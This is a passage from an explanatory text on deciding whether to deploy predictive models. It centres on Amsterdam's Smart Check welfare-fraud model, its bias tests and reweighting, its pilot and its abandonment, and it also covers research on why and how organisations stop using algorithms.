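- **Staff now choose by unaided judgement, and the model beats them on old cases.** The record since Burgess makes this likely, and refusing the model would preserve the staff's mistakes.
- **A flag brings help that is too scarce for everyone**, which makes it easier to defend drawing lots.
- **The main doubt is whether the response works**, which old records often can't settle.
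- **People are being lost while the team waits**, as in the example of the school, and a small trial could start soon.

During a trial, the burden of proof should stay with the organisation that wants the model. It should write down in advance what result would end the project, and pay for appeals from the first day.

The readmission model may never meet that burden. Assume again that the programme prevents half of returns. Then 7% of all patients would return if the hospital used the model to choose whom to support, and 7.5% if it used the simple rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the hospital would need about 42,000 patients in each group, which would take seven years. Testing the programme itself would need only several hundred patients. The hospital should start with the simple rule, find out whether the programme works, and consider the model only if running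 it costs almost nothing extra.

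## How do organisations decide in practice?

Few organisations publish how they decided whether to use a predictive model. Amsterdam is an exception. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It redesigned the model when tests showed bias, added controls, tried it on real applicants, and dropped it in 2023. It also let journalists examine the model and its results.

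### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to the city's investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. Meanwhile, the applicant may have to wait for money they need. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article written with MIT Technology Review.

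Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. It expected to save up to €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

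The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model similar to the one that exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. The model chosen had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnicity.

The label, "investigation-worthy", was harder to defend because the city admitted that staff interpreted the term subjectively. The model learned to predict it from 3,400 past investigations. The journalists' account of their methods, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, points out that the model therefore learned only from people whom someone had already decided to investigate. More than half of these training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers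 flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

### Tests on old applications

Before using the model on anyone, the team ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Measures of fairness can conflict, so the city had to pick one. It compared the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

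By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

A different measure would have made this first model look worse for Dutch applicants instead. In one set of results, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong for 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch.

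The team also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers can count each of the 60 as 50/60 of a case and each of the 40 as 50/40, so that each group contributes 50 cases labelled worth investigating. They adjust the remaining cases the other way, so that each group also contributes 50 labelled not worth investigating. An input that mainly indicates nationality is then less useful for predicting the label. The city's actual weights worked in the same direction.

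After the change, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to go ahead with a pilot.

However, this redesign left the labels unchanged. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with migrants' applications, reweighting offset their bias on average but could not identify which labels were wrong. If the labels were right, reweighting made the model learn a false pattern. The team also corrected only for nationality. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap.

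### Advice the city took, and advice it did not

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop. The team had first presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021.

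The council objected to year of birth as an input, which it considered discriminatory. It also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other inputs, then continued.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belonged to several groups at once. The model might still be unfair to migrant women, for example, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and such biases would be hard to detect. He thought the city had used every recommended tool on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

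The council and de Zwart both objected to the model's purpose. The city could remove an input, but changing the inputs would not have answered that objection.

The team did plan several controls. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three stages of human review. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would also receive training and instructions on how to avoid trusting the model too much. These controls protected applicants better against a wrong rejection than against a needless investigation, because only the first check came before the investigation began.

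### What the live pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to the journalists, the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the ones worth investigating. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

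The city describes the pilot more favourably in its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The sources also disagree about what the city could compare the model with. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a person reviewed each application as well. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city had no caseworker results from the same months.

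The journalists' account of the model's performance is easier to check than the city's, because they published their data and code, while the city's summary contains no figures. But the journalists had to rely on the city to run their tests, since privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

"Inconclusive" may better describe the pilot's findings on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. That would be 80 men and 98 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, which would have taken a year or more at the pilot's pace. If the model made more mistakes than this, a smaller sample would have been enough.

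The extra flags have a simpler explanation. The city flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, but the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy. Suppose the true share was 50% in the training data and 7% among new applicants, and nothing else differed. The odds for someone who scores 0.56 are then

0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

This corresponds to a probability of about 9%, so the city would have investigated people who were very unlikely to have done anything wrong. The 7% is only a guide, because it is the share caseworkers flagged, not the share that deserved investigation. But Lighthouse Reports also suspects the threshold was too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it. The team could probably have spotted the problem before the pilot from figures it already had.

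The early tests revealed the first model's bias against migrants and the caseworkers' bias against women. Only the pilot showed that the corrected model flagged too many people and that its errors now affected different groups. The journalists later found that the model had also been more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city's bias analysis had not covered parenthood.

### Was Amsterdam right to stop?

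Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. But in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and nobody could say with certainty that it met this condition. The council accepted the decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

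Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because Amsterdam went back to a process it had tested and found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

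Others thought the city should never have started. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said Amsterdam would not use AI again to evaluate welfare applicants.

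Stopping was reasonable given the evidence from the pilot. The city had no clear sign that the model was better than its caseworkers, and each wrong flag could expose someone to an intrusive investigation. Its reason for stopping was weaker, because no test can prove with certainty that a model does not discriminate, and the caseworkers could not have met that condition either.

Before the pilot, the city could have written a better rule that set the largest acceptable gap in wrong flags and the number of applications needed to measure it. It could then have collected the extra data without consequences for applicants, as it did in the first test. Berkers is also right that stopping the model left the older problem of caseworker bias unsolved. The city had evidence of that bias and could have acted on it with or without a model.

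### When do organisations stop?

Amsterdam's decision is unusual among public cases because it came during a pilot. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, searched a public repository of 2,109 entries on incidents involving AI and other algorithms. They found 91 entries describing AI systems that an organisation had abandoned. The organisation stopped only after deployment in 77 of these cases (85%), at the proposal stage in about 5%, and during a pilot in another 5%.

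Ethical concerns were among the reasons in 81 of the 91 cases, most often concerns about discrimination or about privacy and security. For some of the other reasons, the paper gives different figures in its text and its table. For example, organisational problems are listed for 3 cases in the text and 10 in the table.

The researchers also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, and the answers were very different. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects, most of which seem to have ended before deployment. Nearly all had run into technical problems, such as data that were hard to collect or label. Resources were a reason in half of them, for instance because the work was taking too long or buying an existing tool was easier. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three.

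Each source misses much of what the other contains. Like other incident collections, the repository relies on public reports, so it contains few models that companies dropped for lack of data. Ethical concerns are bound to be common in it because it collects incidents and controversies. The survey reached more of the unpublicised failures, but it relied on a few volunteers recruited through professional networks. Several of their projects were chatbots or other language-model tools, which may fail for different reasons from a readmission model. Neither source can show what share of predictive models organisations reject.

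Two of the survey's projects show why it helps to question the data early. One team wanted to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuses. It had only proxies for abuse, such as news reports about offending vessels, so it stopped while still defining the problem. Another team, which was looking for fraudulent cryptocurrency users, also lacked reliable labels but did not stop until it was retraining its model. If the second team had begun by writing down what it would ask an oracle, it might have noticed the gap months earlier.

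Most respondents reported no specific process for deciding whether to build a system or give it up. They also described five projects that they thought their organisations should have stopped but did not. One was a system for detecting disease outbreaks.

### Who has the power to stop a model?

In Amsterdam, the power to decide lay with an alderman, Groot Wassink, who had to answer for the result in public. He later told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes growing political pressure before the city ended the project, Smart Check. The Participation Council could only give advice. The city council heard about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development and shortly before the pilot, and nobody asked it to vote on whether the pilot should go ahead.

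In companies, the people who look for failures often cannot stop a launch. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, which gave the teams little reason to welcome a review that might delay a launch. Some reviews were optional. A team that assessed part of a system might have no authority to act on its findings, and sometimes nobody was sure whose job the assessment was. Under the US bank guidance, a review by people with so little influence would not count as effective challenge.

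The interviewers also asked what these practitioners thought of FMEA and STPA. Most liked the structure that the two methods would bring, but they foresaw several difficulties:

- FMEA asks for a likelihood score, and one researcher said that with some social risks you cannot tell whether the chance is 10% or 90%.
- STPA needs a diagram of the whole system, which another researcher had found it very hard to get people to write down.
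- STPA also needs several teams to cooperate, and participants wanted evidence that it worked before they invested in it.
- When they described the effect of a failure, they were unsure how far to put users' interests ahead of the company's.

One product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and dramatically change their incentives. Participants were giving first impressions after only a five-minute introduction to each method, with examples about a car tyre and a surgical technique. Most participants worked for large technology companies. A hospital that already holds formal safety reviews might find the methods easier to adopt, although its staff would still need time for them.

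If nobody inside an organisation can or will stop a model, outsiders may force the decision. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which led at least one organisation to abandon the system. Typically, someone discovered the algorithm or the harm it did, critics gathered and publicised evidence, and the owner eventually had to respond.

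Publicity could get an algorithm dropped quickly. Oregon decided to halt a child welfare screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it, although the project had been running for four years. Court challenges were much slower. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. Most organisations that gave up an algorithm did so by choice, without a court order or a new law.

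Critics can act earlier if they know about a model before its launch. Missouri announced its plans for a home care algorithm, which gave legal aid groups and researchers time to work with nurses and estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public found out. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that governments used on people who might not know they were being scored.

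Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases, so 24 out of 40 is not a general success rate. Campaigns, like incident records, can miss a bad proxy because they start only after someone notices a problem.

An organisation with the power to stop using a model may still find it hard to do so if it has no replacement. When US courts ruled against algorithms that decided who could receive care, officials had to quickly set up a new process and train human assessors. A hospital can avoid this by keeping its simple rule ready and making sure ward staff still know how to use it.

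### What record do they keep?

Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use since September 2023. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. It omits the results of the pilot and the reason for stopping, so officials in another city could easily read it as a recommendation.

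In *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom calls for the Netherlands to make the register compulsory and to require municipalities to publish their impact assessments. It also asks municipalities to examine whether an algorithm is necessary before they introduce one. These changes would help outsiders find out about models, but they would not have filled the gap here. Smart Check already has a register entry that links to an impact assessment, but the entry does not include the outcome.

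Private organisations often leave even less of a record. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners publicly explained why they had abandoned an algorithm, and that most left its past decisions in place. As far as the researchers could tell, Oregon did not reopen the child welfare cases it had closed while using its tool. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, but hundreds of others got no compensation.

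British exam boards were among the exceptions. They withdrew all the grades that an algorithm had assigned to school leavers and replaced them with teachers' assessments. An organisation can correct decisions this way only if it has recorded whom the model scored and what happened to them as a result.

A record is also useful because abandoned models tend to return. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing system PredPol, the company behind it changed its name to Geolitica and went on selling its software to other cities. Many of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed expected their organisations to revisit abandoned projects, for example when they had more time or staff.

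If the hospital decides against its readmission model, it could record on a single page who decided and when, how the model's net benefit compares with that of the simple rule, and that nobody yet knows whether the support programme works. It could also list what should lead it to reconsider, such as a successful trial of the programme or better data on patients who fall ill at home. A manager who proposes the same model five years later could then start by checking whether either has happened.
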